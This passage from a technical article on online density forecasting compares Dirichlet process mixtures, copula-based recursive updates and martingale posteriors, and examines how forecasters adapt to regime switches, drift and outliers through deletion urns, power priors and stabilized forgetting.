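| Dataset | Observations | Variables | Single normal | Kernel estimate | DP mixture | Copula update |
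|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | 26 | 17.8 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 13.0 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 32 | 49.4 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 21.5 |
| Parkinsons | 195 | 16 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 25.7 | 9.9 |
| Wine | 178 | 13 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.6 |

The copula update did best every time, beating the next best method by 1.1 to 10.8 nats per observation. However, the DP mixture was at a disadvantage because Fong and colleagues fitted it with a variational method and a kernel that treats the variables within a cluster as uncorrelated. They did this because MCMC required too much computation and a more flexible kernel proved unreliable. A single normal distribution with correlations beat the DP mixture on three of the four datasets.

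They chose ρ by minimising the cumulative log loss over the training sequence, which the recursion computes anyway. An online forecaster can do the same with past data. It also needs a warm-up sample to standardise the data, which they recommend doing before using a standard normal p₀.

If the forecaster stores the curve on a fixed grid of points, each observation takes the same amount of computation, but interpolation introduces some error. Without a grid, finding the PIT value of a new observation requires repeating all the earlier updates at that point. The 10,000th observation therefore takes about 10,000 copula evaluations, roughly as many evaluations as the particle filter needs.

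### Uncertainty from the forecast alone

These recursions yield a forecast but no posterior distribution. A forecaster may still want one, for instance to judge how far to trust an estimated 30% chance that a machine part fails before hour 12. Fong and colleagues recover it by simulating the data that have not yet arrived, a procedure they call predictive resampling:

1. Start from the current forecast pₙ and draw a value from it.
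2. Update the forecast as if that value were a real observation.
3. Repeat for several thousand steps, until the forecast stops changing appreciably, and compute the quantity of interest from the final curve.
4. Go back to pₙ and run the simulation again, many times over.

The distribution of the results is the martingale posterior. Anyone who had seen all the data would know the quantity exactly, so uncertainty about it is uncertainty about the missing data. The martingale condition ensures that the simulated forecasts converge and that their average across simulations equals the starting forecast.

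If the forecasts come from an ordinary Bayesian model, a theorem published by Joseph Doob in 1949 implies that this procedure gives the ordinary posterior. For example, take a normal model with kernel variance 1, a prior N(0, 1) on the mean and ten observations, so that the posterior variance of the mean is 1/11. When the forecaster simulates observation i + 1, the posterior mean moves by a random amount with variance 1/((i + 1)(i + 2)). From i = 10 onwards, these variances are 1/(11 × 12), 1/(12 × 13) and so on, and they add up to 1/11, the posterior variance.

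With the copula update, the simulation needs only uniform random numbers, because the PIT value of a draw from the forecast is uniform. On the 82 galaxy velocities, Fong and colleagues tuned ρ and computed the density in 0.5 seconds, then drew 1,000 posterior samples in 2 seconds. MCMC for a DP mixture took 25 seconds to draw the same number of samples, which were not independent. The copula times exclude 10 to 20 seconds of compilation and were measured on a GPU, while MCMC ran on a CPU. The two posteriors were similar, but the copula method favoured four peaks in the density and the DP mixture favoured five.

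Predictive resampling is also the reason for the larger weight. Fong and colleagues found that 1/(n + 1) works well for forecasting but gives too little posterior uncertainty. In Fortini and Petrone's approximation for predictive recursion, the posterior variance is proportional to the sum of the squared future weights, so doubling the weights doubles the posterior standard deviation. A forecaster who needs only the next density can use the smaller weight, which also makes the forecast depend less on the order of the observations.

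Even the larger weight may not be enough. In *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, Battiston and Cappello (2026) simulated 100 datasets from random mixtures and checked how often the 95% posterior band contained the true curve. The medians below are for datasets of 200 observations.

| Method | Average error | Width of band | Share of the curve inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP mixture, MCMC | 0.009 | 0.046 | 93% |
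| Copula update | 0.013 | 0.040 | 54% |
| Recursive kernel estimate | 0.011 | 0.044 | 77% |

The band is far too narrow, containing about half of the curve when it should contain 95%, even though the data came from the kind of mixture that a DP mixture suits best.

### Forecasts that break the martingale condition

The kernel estimate in that table does not satisfy the martingale condition. Battiston and Cappello show that a recursive kernel estimate satisfies it only when the kernel has zero width. Each simulated observation is drawn from a smoothed density, and the update smooths it again, so the forecasts spread out as the simulation continues.

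A simpler case has the same fault. Suppose the forecaster issues a normal curve with fixed variance σ², centred on the running average of the data. After ten observations, the forecast variance is σ² for the next value but σ²(1 + 1/121) for the value after that, because the next value will move the average. The difference is 0.8% of the variance and shrinks like 1/n², where n is the number of observations.

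Battiston and Cappello proved that if such discrepancies shrink fast enough, the sequence is still asymptotically exchangeable and predictive resampling remains usable. They measure the discrepancy at each step by the largest difference between the probabilities that the forecasts for the next value and the one after it give to the same event. It is enough that a bound on these differences has a finite expected sum over all steps. The running average meets this condition. The kernel estimate meets it when its bandwidth shrinks exponentially during the simulation, but the slower rates usual in density estimation do not satisfy their version of the condition. The kernel rules introduced a small bias but appeared less sensitive to the order of the data than the copula update.

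### Regression and bounded data

Many forecasts depend on other measurements, such as temperature in a forecast of electricity demand. The DP priors designed for this situation give no simple formula for updating the posterior after each observation. Lin and Tokdar adapt predictive recursion by making an observation's weight depend on its distance from the conditions being forecast, so an observation made at 30 degrees strongly affects the forecast for 29 degrees and barely affects the forecast for 5 degrees.

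The recursion was used to forecast the share of votes in favour, from five variables, in 14,505 votes on management proposals at US companies. It took 51 seconds, including averaging over 20 orderings, while two Bayesian methods used for comparison took 20 minutes and 2.4 hours. The three methods had practically the same check loss on held-out data. For one setting of the variables, the run time is linear in the number of observations, so an online forecaster who meets a new setting at every step has to pass through the history each time.

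The copula update also extends to regression, with mixed results. When predicting wine quality from 11 measurements, Fong and colleagues' version had a log loss of 1.14, compared with 0.50 for a Gaussian process, a standard flexible regression method. The copula version was better on two of the other three datasets.

Liu, Yiu and Fong (2026), in *Recursive moment updates for scalable Bayesian nonparametric regression*, speed up the update by keeping only a mean and a variance for each setting of the variables. After every copula update, they replace the resulting density with a normal curve that has the same mean and variance. On 200 simulated observations, forecasts and 1,000 posterior samples took 0.4 seconds, compared with 180 seconds for the full copula version. A variant with heavier tails limits the influence of outliers. However, the forecast loses the flexible shape that motivated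 the DP mixture. For the parts from two factories, it would again be one broad curve around 30 hours unless one of the variables identified the factory.

For regression, *Martingale posteriors for flexible regression via recursive least squares* (2026) avoids order dependence in the posterior mean by replacing the copula with the standard recursive formula for least squares.

Rooijakkers and Fong (2026), in *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes*, point out that the normal copula density falls to zero at both ends of the range, however close to an end the latest observation lies. This is a problem for quantities with hard limits, such as a wind farm's output as a share of its capacity. Starting from a uniform forecast between 0 and 1, an observation of 0.999 would add nothing to the density at 1. They use the Frank copula, whose density stays positive at the ends. With its parameter set to 5,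 an observation of 0.75 produces a bump whose height at 1 is 1.44. The Frank copula density is also bounded, which let them prove that the simulated densities converge with several variables. Fong and colleagues had not obtained this result for the normal copula.

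## What does an ordinary Dirichlet process forecaster do when the data change?

An exact DP mixture treats observations as exchangeable, so it gives old and new ones equal weight. After a change, it adapts only as fast as new data accumulate relative to the old.

Time series often do not fit the assumption of exchangeability, which Fortini and Petrone describe as natural for random sampling. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) gives stock prices as an example of data that an exchangeable sequence models poorly. In *Streaming Inference for Infinite Non-Stationary Clustering*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2022) object to another property of the Chinese restaurant process, that a missing observation does not affect the probabilities of the others. If a sensor goes offline for a month after 1,000 readings, the forecast for the next reading is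 the same as if the gap had lasted a minute, although the source has had far longer to change.

### A sudden switch

Suppose regime A produces 1,000 observations from N(0, 1), and the source then switches permanently to regime B, N(5, 1). The forecaster uses the same kernel and base distribution as in the running example, with α = 1. After m observations from B, the cluster for B has weight m/(1,001 + m). The weight is 9% after 100 observations and reaches 50% only after about 1,000.

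The natural benchmark is a forecaster that is given the time of the switch and puts all its weight on one new cluster from then on. By the partition formula, the ordinary forecaster's log loss on the first observation from B exceeds the benchmark's by ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats. The excess is ln 1,002 on the second observation, ln(1,003/2), or 6.2 nats, on the third, and ln(1,100/99), or 2.4 nats, on the hundredth. The total excess over the first hundred observations is 336.5 nats.

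The excess per observation shrinks but never reaches zero. For large m it is about 1,000/m nats, so the total grows like 1,000 ln m. The total is about 1,390 nats after 1,000 observations from B and about 3,360 after 10,000.

These figures are for a known partition, with all the A values in one cluster and all the B values in another, and include only the density from B's curve. A real DP mixture does slightly better because the other curves add a little density when a value from B falls between the two means. After 100 observations from B, this extra density lowers the expected excess on the next one by less than 0.1 nats.

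A better approximation to the posterior could not remove this loss, because an exact DP mixture has the same total log loss for every ordering of the data. Under the simplifications above, dividing all 1,100 observations, including the 1,000 from A, into their two clusters adds 343 nats to the loss. If the B values had been scattered at random among the A values, even a forecaster who knew that one value in eleven came from B would have lost about 335 nats on average by not knowing which regime came next. The DP forecaster is therefore close to the best possible on shuffled data. It loses the same 343 nats on the ordered data, where a forecaster who notices the switch can avoid most of that loss.

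### Comparison with a single normal curve

The table gives the expected excess log loss on the next observation, relative to a forecaster who knows that the current density is N(5, 1). The first single normal learns its mean and variance from all the data, and the second learns its mean but keeps its variance at 1. The calculation ignores the small errors in estimating means and variances.

| Observations from B so far | DP mixture | One normal, learned variance | One normal, fixed variance |
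|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 | 9.9 | 12.3 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

After 100 observations from B, the fixed-variance normal is centred at 0.45, more than four standard deviations from the new data. The learned-variance normal has the same centre, but its variance has grown to 3.1, which reduces the penalty. The DP mixture already has a curve with the right centre and width, and its only error is giving that curve too little weight.

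The DP mixture loses that advantage to the fixed-variance normal once B has produced about 11,000 observations. By then the normal's mean is close to 5, while the mixture still puts about 8% of its probability on the old regime. The normal's excess loss falls like 1/m², and the mixture's only like 1/m.

Casado and Pérez (2022), in *Dirichlet process mixture models for non-stationary data streams*, measured the effect of abrupt changes on a streaming variational DP mixture. They generated 20 batches of 1,000 points from four normal clusters in two dimensions, and randomly moved and resized the clusters every batch or every fourth batch. The ordinary method, which used each batch's posterior as the prior for the next, followed the new cluster positions more slowly and less accurately than a version that learned how much to forget. Its density scores were also worse when the clusters changed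 every batch. Each score came from 500 test points in the batch the method had just learned from, so even 1,000 new observations did not fully correct the forecast.

### Does learning α help?

A larger concentration parameter α hardly helps here and can make the forecasts slightly worse. It raises the chance of opening B's cluster, but once that cluster exists, α appears only in the denominator, where it is added to a count of more than 1,000 observations.

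Suppose α has an exponential prior with mean 1. After 1,000 observations in a single cluster, its posterior mean is about 0.12, because no second cluster has appeared. The first observation from B then has a chance of about 1 in 8,200 of starting a cluster, instead of 1 in 1,001 with α fixed at 1, which adds about 2 nats to the loss. Later observations recover less than 0.1 nats of this.

*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of the first effect. When the data come from a finite mixture with clearly separated components, the posterior for α shrinks to zero as observations accumulate, under mild conditions on the prior for α. This helps recover the correct number of clusters, which is the paper's aim, but it also means that a forecaster gives the next change less probability after a long stable period.

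Even choosing α in hindsight would help little. The value that minimises the loss on the first 100 observations from B, about 10.6, reduces that loss by 1.5 of the 336.5 nats. It would also have greatly increased the expected number of clusters during regime A, when no extra clusters were needed.

### Isolated outliers

Slow adaptation is an advantage when the unusual value is a one-off. Suppose a single value of 10, perhaps from a faulty sensor, arrives after the 1,000 observations from A, and the source then continues as before. On that value, the fixed-variance normal has a log loss of 50.9 nats and the learned-variance normal about 49. The DP mixture has a log loss of 14.0 nats, because its new-cluster curve still puts some density at 10.

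The outlier then has its own cluster with weight 1/1,002. The resulting loss of weight on A's cluster adds about 0.7 nats to the forecaster's total log loss over the next 1,000 observations. The new cluster also helps if the fault recurs, since the log loss on a second value of 10 would be only 8.4 nats.

The forecaster treats this outlier the same way as the first observation of a new regime, giving the next value about a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining the same cluster. That is sensible for faults that occur at random, but after a real switch the probability stays too low for hundreds of observations. Most people who saw three values near 10 in a row would suspect that the source had changed. The ordinary forecaster gives the fourth value only about a 0.3% chance of joining them, the same as if the three had been spread over the whole history.

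### Regimes that return

Suppose that A produces 1,000 observations, B produces the next 1,000, and then A returns. The forecaster still has A's cluster, with an accurate centre and about half of the total weight. On the first observation after the return, its log loss exceeds that of a forecaster told that A was back by only ln(2,001/1,000), or 0.69 nats. Over the first 100 observations, the excess is 67 nats, compared with 336.5 when B was new. A forecaster that kept only the latest 1,000 observations would have none left from A, and its excess would be about 332 nats, plus a few more while it learned A's mean again.

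Long memory is therefore useful when the forecaster gets no warning that an earlier regime is returning. It helps less with a warning, because the forecaster can quickly relearn a single mean. It helps more when each regime has a complicated shape made up of many clusters, or is too brief for the forecaster to relearn each time.

Casado and Pérez's second experiment is closer to this case. Each batch contained images of handwritten digits, compressed to 50 numbers per image, from one of four sources chosen at random: clean images or one of three kinds of noisy ones. The set of digits also varied from batch to batch. The same sources kept coming back, so old clusters could become useful again, and all the methods had comparable test likelihoods. However, the ordinary update needed more clusters than the best forgetting method. Casado and Pérez note that the test likelihood does not penalise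 extra clusters.

### The long-run average

If regimes keep returning, the proportion of time spent in each may converge. If A is active 90% of the time and B 10%, the long-run average density is 0.9 N(0, 1) + 0.1 N(5, 1), and the DP mixture's forecast approaches it.

A DP mixture averages over densities f, each of which treats the observations as independent draws. The posterior weight of f is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−L), where L is the total log loss of f on the data. Over a long record, the loss per observation approaches the expected loss of f under the long-run average density of the data. Log loss is proper, so this expected loss is lowest when f equals that average. For any other density, the extra total loss grows in proportion to the number of observations, so its posterior weight shrinks exponentially.

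Because the forecaster ignores the order of the data, its loss per observation then exceeds that of a forecaster who always knows the current regime by a constant amount, which more data do not reduce. In the 90/10 example, this excess is 0.33 nats. For equally common and well-separated regimes, it is ln 2 (0.69) nats with two regimes and ln 10 (2.3) nats with ten.

Statisticians have studied such limits as a problem of misspecification, in which the model does not contain the true density. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior settles on a set of parameter values, called the asymptotic carrier. The set may contain more than one point, and in one of his examples the posterior never converges. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*,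 extended the theory to flexible models, including normal mixtures with a DP prior on the mixing distribution. For these mixtures, the posterior concentrates around the mixture with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density, at a rate of ln n/√n. They assumed that the cluster centres lie in a bounded interval and that the true density is nowhere more than a constant multiple of its best approximation.

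A forecaster cares more about predictive densities than about the posterior. Martin and Hong (2012) proved in *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* that the expected extra loss of successive forecasts, relative to the best density in the model, tends to zero on average over time. Their result requires only that the prior put enough probability close to that best density.

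All of these theorems assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, so they do not apply directly to data that switch between regimes. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give an extension to independent observations whose distribution varies, which they call preliminary. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, allows complicated dependence between observations. The main requirement is that the log likelihood ratio between each hypothesis and the true process, divided by the number of observations, converges to a constant. The posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses whose constant is closest to zero, provided that the prior and the data source jointly satisfy several further conditions. Shalizi doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee this concentration.

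Every hypothesis in the DP mixture treats the data as independent draws from some density f. The average log loss of f per observation exceeds that of the true process by the sum of two terms. The first is the divergence of f from the long-run average density, which learning can reduce to zero if the mixture is flexible enough. The second is the information that past observations carry about the next one, which is the same for every f. It is zero if the regime is drawn independently at every step and large if each regime lasts a long time.

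### Gradual drift

A source that drifts steadily in one direction has no long-run average density, so the limit theorems do not apply. Suppose each observation is normal with variance 1 and a mean that has moved at a constant speed from 0 to D. The past data are spread evenly between 0 and D, with density falling off gradually at both ends, and the newest observations always fall near the leading end.

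If the mixture reproduces this smear exactly, which is a favorable assumption, its expected log loss on the next observation is ln D + 1, provided D is several standard deviations. A forecaster who knows the current mean has an expected loss of 1.42 nats. The excess depends on how far the mean has moved and hardly on how fast it moved.

| Distance drifted, D | DP mixture | One normal, learned variance | One normal, fixed variance |
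|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 1,250 |

The flexible shape gains less than 0.2 nats over a single wide normal curve, because both forecasters spread their probability over places the source has left. The excess keeps growing, but only logarithmically. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* says that the crucial question for time series is which components of the model to treat as exchangeable. In this example, the changes between successive observations are a better choice than the observations. The changes have a stable distribution with variance 2, so a forecaster that learned it and added the forecast change to the latest value would have a constant excess of ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats.

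Drift also makes the clusters hard to interpret. With a fixed kernel width, the mixture covers the drifting data with a chain of overlapping clusters and adds more as the mean moves on. With a learned width, it can cover a long stretch with one broad cluster. In neither case does the number of clusters correspond to the number of regimes. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) notes that, if the data do not come from a finite mixture of the assumed curves, the inferred number of clusters can be expected to grow without limit as data accumulate. Models that assume a finite number of components have a similar problem. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that, when the shape of the assumed curves is even slightly wrong, the posterior for that number concentrates away from the truth. Extra clusters do little harm to a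 forecast, but they add to the computation for each update.

In *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes*, Blei and Frazier (2009) tested mixtures on news coverage, which drifts over time. They fitted the mixtures to the words of 2,777 *New York Times* articles from one month and predicted the last 250, which covered three days. The ordinary Chinese restaurant process had a lower predictive likelihood than versions that favoured recent articles in almost every setting they tried, and the best version lowered the weight of articles more than about 14 days old. They found the same ordering on 12 years of papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, when the weight of older papers fell off after about two years. These tests predicted each document as a whole from a fitted model and did not update after every observation, but the age of the data mattered within a few weeks for the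 news articles and a few years for the NIPS papers. Rules that let old observations fade, such as those in *Generalized Polya Urn for Time-varying Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2012), give up exchangeability to take the age of the data into account.

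## How can a Dirichlet process forecaster be made to forget?

An ordinary DP mixture adapts slowly after a break because every past observation counts fully towards the cluster weights. The most direct remedy is to remove old observations from the count. If done carefully, this keeps the forecaster's memory short while the prior remains a Dirichlet process at every step.

### A restaurant that customers leave

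François Caron, Manuel Davy and Arnaud Doucet set out the rule in *Generalized Polya Urn for Time-varying Dirichlet Process Mixtures*. At each time step, the forecaster

1. deletes some of the past cluster assignments;
2. moves each surviving cluster slightly;
3. assigns the new observation by the restaurant rule, counting only the assignments that survive.

Under uniform deletion, each assignment survives a step with probability λ, the retention rate, independently of the others. With λ = 1 this is the ordinary restaurant process, and with λ = 0 the partitions at successive steps are independent. The forecaster can instead use a sliding window, which drops every assignment older than a fixed age. It can also delete a whole cluster, chosen with probability proportional to its size, or combine the rules by using uniform deletion on most steps and whole-cluster deletion on a few.

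With α = 2 and clusters of 5, 2 and 1 observations, the ordinary rule assigns the next observation to these clusters with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and to a new cluster with probability 0.2. If the deletion step removes one member of the largest cluster and the only member of the smallest, the remaining clusters have sizes 4 and 2. Their probabilities become 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability of a new cluster rises to 0.25. Because the smallest cluster no longer exists, a later value near its old centre would have to start a new one.

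A centre drawn from the base distribution G₀ must still follow G₀ after it moves in step 2. If G₀ is N(0, 9), one suitable rule is to multiply the centre by 0.999 and add normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.134. The variance stays at 0.998 × 9 + 0.018 = 9. Moving the centres lets a cluster follow gradual drift, whereas deletion alone changes only the weights.

### Why the prior survives the deletions

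The proof is by induction and assumes that the surviving assignments at one step follow the restaurant process's partition formula. Uniform deletion and the sliding window both drop assignments independently of the clusters. The partition is exchangeable, so any subset left by either method has the same distribution as a restaurant process with the same number of customers.

Deleting a whole cluster needs a different argument. The numerator of the partition formula contains one factor α(nₖ − 1)! for each cluster, so deleting a cluster removes its factor and leaves the numerator for the others. With α = 2 and clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the numerator is 192 = 48 × 4, and deleting the cluster of 5 removes the 48. The remaining clusters of 2 and 1 then have probability 4/(2 × 3 × 4) = 1/6, the same as if three customers had entered an empty restaurant.

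The forecaster should choose which cluster to delete with probability proportional to its size, so a cluster of 5 out of 8 observations is deleted with probability 5/8 however the other three are divided. If the forecaster instead chose each of the K clusters with probability 1/K, the choice would depend on how many other clusters there were, and the survivors would no longer follow the formula. Kingman proved the result for size-biased deletion in 1978. For the Pitman–Yor process, the correct rule depends on the discount d. According to *Generalized Pólya Urn for Time-Varying Pitman-Yor Processes* (Caron, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2017), every cluster should be equally likely to be deleted when d equals α.

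After the deletions, the new observation joins a cluster by the ordinary Chinese restaurant rule, so the partition still follows a Chinese restaurant process. The mixing distribution at any single time is therefore a DP with the same α and G₀, and these parameters have the same interpretation at step 10,000 as at step 1. Caron and colleagues note that several other time-varying urn models lack this property, including Blei and Frazier's distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process.

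The model depends on how the forecaster groups the data. With n observations per step, it retains an average of nλ/(1 − λ) past assignments. A forecaster who processes hourly readings in pairs therefore retains twice as many on average as one who processes them singly with the same λ.

### The switch from A to B with a short memory

With one observation per step and λ = 0.98, the number of past assignments retained has mean 0.98/0.02 = 49 and standard deviation about 5. Including the newest observation, the forecaster retains about 50 assignments, whether the stream has run for a thousand steps or a million.

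In the earlier stream, 1,000 observations from N(0, 1) precede a permanent switch to N(5, 1), with α = 1. Forgetting raises the new-cluster curve's weight at the switch from 1/1,001 to 1/50, which lowers the loss on the first observation after the switch by 3 nats. After m observations from N(5, 1), their cluster has an average of 49(1 − 0.98ᵐ) surviving members, so its weight is about 0.98(1 − 0.98ᵐ). This weight passes one half after 36 observations and reaches 85% after 100, compared with only 9% for the ordinary forecaster.

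The table compares retention rates using these average counts. The excess loss is relative to the forecaster who is told about the switch.

| Retention rate λ | Average past assignments alive | Observations from B until its weight passes half | Excess log loss on the first 100 from B | Weight on a new cluster in a stable period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 15 | 38 | 5% |
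| 0.98 | 49 | 36 | 78 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 70 | 125 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 336.5 | 0.1% |

A particle filter passes one half somewhat sooner than in the table, because particles that happen to have deleted more of A's assignments give the new values a higher density, and resampling copies those particles.

In a stable regime, this speed raises the forecaster's log loss at every step. With λ = 0.98, the new-cluster curve always keeps a weight of 2%, which increases the loss by at most −ln 0.98 ≈ 0.02 nats per observation. In an ordinary DP mixture, this weight falls towards zero.

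The density is also noisier. An average in which each observation counts 0.98 times as much as the next one has the same variance as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 99 observations. Estimating a cluster's centre this way adds 0.005 nats per observation to the log loss, compared with 0.0005 for a plain average of 1,000. Each further parameter estimated this way, such as a weight or a width, adds about the same amount. A ten-cluster mixture has 29 parameters in total, which together add about 0.15 nats per observation.

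Forgetting works poorly when old regimes return. After 300 observations from B, the chance that any of A's assignments survives is about 11%, and after 1,000 it is practically zero. If A then returned, the forecaster would lose the same 78 nats over the next 100 observations, plus a few more while it learned A's mean again, whereas the ordinary forecaster loses 67. Models that store regimes and the switches between them, such as infinite hidden Markov models, are designed for this case.

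### Tests of the deletion urn

Caron, Davy and Doucet tested their method on 1,000 observations, one per step, drawn from a changing mixture of normal distributions. Peaks appeared or disappeared abruptly at steps 301 and 601, and one peak moved smoothly from 0 to −1.5 between steps 701 and 850. They used a particle filter with 1,000 particles and α = 3. At each step, they used uniform deletion with probability 0.98 and whole-cluster deletion otherwise.

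Each particle had its own value of the retention rate λ, which could change slightly at every step, by about 0.004 when λ was near 0.98. The filter's estimate of λ fell suddenly at the first break, and the average number of living assignments fell with it. While the density was stable, that number grew, so the forecast used more of the past. At step 601, two minor peaks vanished from the true density, and the filter dropped their clusters while keeping the main one.

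The estimated density followed both the breaks and the drift. However, the only evidence is plots of the true and estimated densities, without log losses or a comparison with another method.

Whole-cluster deletion probably matters more than you would expect from its 2% frequency. Suppose the forecaster in the A-to-B stream used this combination of rules with λ fixed at 0.98. Just before the first observation from B, about 2% of the particles would delete A's cluster and start with an empty restaurant. Those particles put all their weight on the new-cluster curve, while the rest put only 1/50 on it, so after one observation from B they make up about half of the sample. Their next forecast puts about half its weight on B. In a stable period, particles that delete their cluster forecast badly, and most of them disappear over the next few resampling steps.

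Caron and colleagues also checked calibration on real data, the locations of farms infected with foot-and-mouth disease in England in 2001. They used a seven-day window, an upper limit for the incubation period, and kept the 1,000 most probable partitions at each step instead of a random sample. The PIT values of successive cases, converted to a normal scale, lay close to the expected line for both map coordinates. Caron and colleagues consider this a relatively good fit for a model with no information about where the farms are.

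Forgetting also helps with computation. Caron and colleagues point out that it drastically limits the build-up of errors in a particle filter. With λ = 0.98, an assignment has a 0.2% chance of lasting 300 steps, and any mistake in it disappears when it is deleted. *Forgetting Counts* (Bartlett et al., 2010) deletes counts from a hierarchical Pitman–Yor model for sequences of symbols, so that it runs in constant memory and linear time. The method matched the best sequence predictors of its day.

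### Power priors

A forecaster can also forget without deleting anything, by weakening the last posterior before using it as the next prior. Casado and Pérez do this for batches of data with a power prior:

prior for batch t ∝ (posterior after batch t − 1)^λ × (original prior)^(1 − λ).

For conjugate models, the exponents become weights on the stored statistics. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 members, the kernel variance is 1 and the original prior for its centre is N(0, 9). The posterior precision (inverse variance) is 1,000 + 1/9. With λ = 0.5, the new prior has precision 500 + 1/9, so the 1,000 observations count as 500 and the original prior keeps its full weight. If no more data arrive, repeated steps return the cluster to the original prior. This method is often called exponential forgetting because an observation's weight after k batches is λᵏ.

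Casado and Pérez's method has a posterior over each cluster's mean and variance, but it counts the cluster sizes from scratch in each batch, which works when a batch holds 1,000 points. A forecaster who receives one value at a time would have to discount the cluster sizes as well.

They fix λ by hand in the simplest version. In another version, the method learns one λ for the whole model after each batch, and in the most flexible one it learns a separate λ for each cluster parameter. The learning rule compares two Kullback–Leibler divergences and computes

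ω = (divergence of the new posterior from the original prior) − (its divergence from the last posterior) + γ,

where γ is a constant from the prior on λ. The average retention rate is then 1/(1 − e^(−ω)) − 1/ω. If the new posterior resembles the last one much more than it resembles the original prior, ω is large and the method keeps most of the past. For example, ω = 10 gives a retention rate of 0.9, and ω = −10 gives 0.1. For clusters that held no data, the learned rates settled near 0.5.

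Casado and Pérez ran their synthetic stream of moving clusters ten times. One baseline was given the time of each change and discarded all earlier data at that point. The version with separate rates had nearly the same test likelihood as this baseline, whether the clusters moved every batch or every fourth batch. The version with a single learned rate was numerically unstable and did worse.

They also measured how well each method recovered the true groups, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping.

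| Method | Change every fourth batch | Change every batch | Digit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told when changes occur | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| No forgetting | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| One fixed rate | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| One learned rate | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Separate learned rates | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

On the noisy digit images, forgetting brought no clear gain in density. It improved the grouping, but only by a small amount compared with the variation between batches.

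The fixed rate's poor results are less surprising given that Casado and Pérez tried 0.9 and 0.99 and kept the better one. With 1,000 points per batch, a rate of 0.9 gives past data the weight of about 9,000 observations. That corresponds to a rate of 0.9999 per observation, which forgets much too slowly when the clusters move every 1,000 observations.

### Fading or restarting

Power priors belong to a family of methods called stabilized forgetting, which blend the last posterior with a fixed alternative, typically the original prior. *Learning for non‐stationary Dirichlet processes* (Quinn and Kárný, 2007) extends stabilized forgetting to the DP, so the forecaster can respond to changes in the unknown distribution F without a formal model of how F changes. *Approximate Bayesian Filtering Using Stabilized Forgetting* (Azizi and Quinn) replaces the time-evolution model in Bayesian filtering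 with the same operation, which keeps the calculations tractable.

*Bayesian estimation of forgetting factor in adaptive filtering and change detection* (2012) derives exponential forgetting by assuming only that the distribution of the parameter changes by a bounded Kullback–Leibler divergence from one time to the next.

How the two distributions are blended makes a large difference after a break. A geometric blend multiplies powers of the two densities, as power priors do, while a linear blend averages the densities. Casado and Pérez describe Quinn and Kárný's method as linear.

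For the bare DP, the geometric blend has a simple result. On any finite division of the space, it combines two Dirichlet densities into a third, whose parameters are weighted averages of theirs. After one step of forgetting, F therefore follows a DP with parameter

αG₀ + λ(δ(x₁) + … + δ(xₙ)).

If the forecaster repeats this at each step, an observation k steps old counts as λᵏ of a new one. These counts equal the deletion urn's average counts, so the geometric blend gives the same figures as the table.

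Under the linear blend, the old posterior still holds with probability λ, and the forecaster starts again from the prior with probability 1 − λ. In the A-to-B stream with λ = 0.98, the first observation from B has density proportional to 1/1,001 under the old posterior and to 1 under a restart. The probability of a restart therefore rises from 0.02 to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98/1,001) = 0.95. Over the first 100 observations from B, the excess loss is about 10.5 nats, compared with 78 for the geometric blend.

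The same jump happens after a single outlier. If one faulty reading of 10 arrives during regime A, the forecaster assigns 95% probability to a change of source, and its log loss on the next ordinary reading is about 1.2 nats higher than it should be. It recovers over the following few readings. The linear blend also requires more computation, because each step adds another possible restart time with its own DP posterior. After 10,000 steps there are 10,000 possible restart times, so a practical forecaster has to discard the improbable ones.

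### Moving clusters and drifting weights

The methods above assume little about how the source changes. Other models describe the change explicitly, and some keep the weights fixed while the clusters move. *Bayesian Dynamic Density Estimation* (Rodriguez and ter Horst, 2008) gives each cluster's centre its own linear time-series model, such as a random walk, a trend or a seasonal cycle. The forecast moves each centre one step ahead and widens that cluster's curve to allow for uncertainty about the move.

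If a kernel's centre follows a random walk, the forecaster forgets old observations of it exponentially. Suppose the kernel variance is 1 and the centre takes a random step with variance W before each observation. The posterior variance of the centre then stops shrinking, and each new observation moves the estimate by a constant fraction of the forecast error. That fraction is 1 − λ, where λ is the retention rate, when W = (1 − λ)²/λ. For λ = 0.98, W is about 0.0004, which means the centre is assumed to move by about 0.02 kernel standard deviations per observation.

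Rodriguez and ter Horst tested their model on 13 periods of 20 observations each. The data came from two fixed normal distributions, and the weight of one rose from 0.2 to 0.8. This was hard for a model with constant weights, which needed between five and nine clusters to imitate the shift. Even so, its density estimates were usually closer to the truth than kernel density estimates made separately for each period. In about half of the 15 simulations, its estimates were closer in every period.

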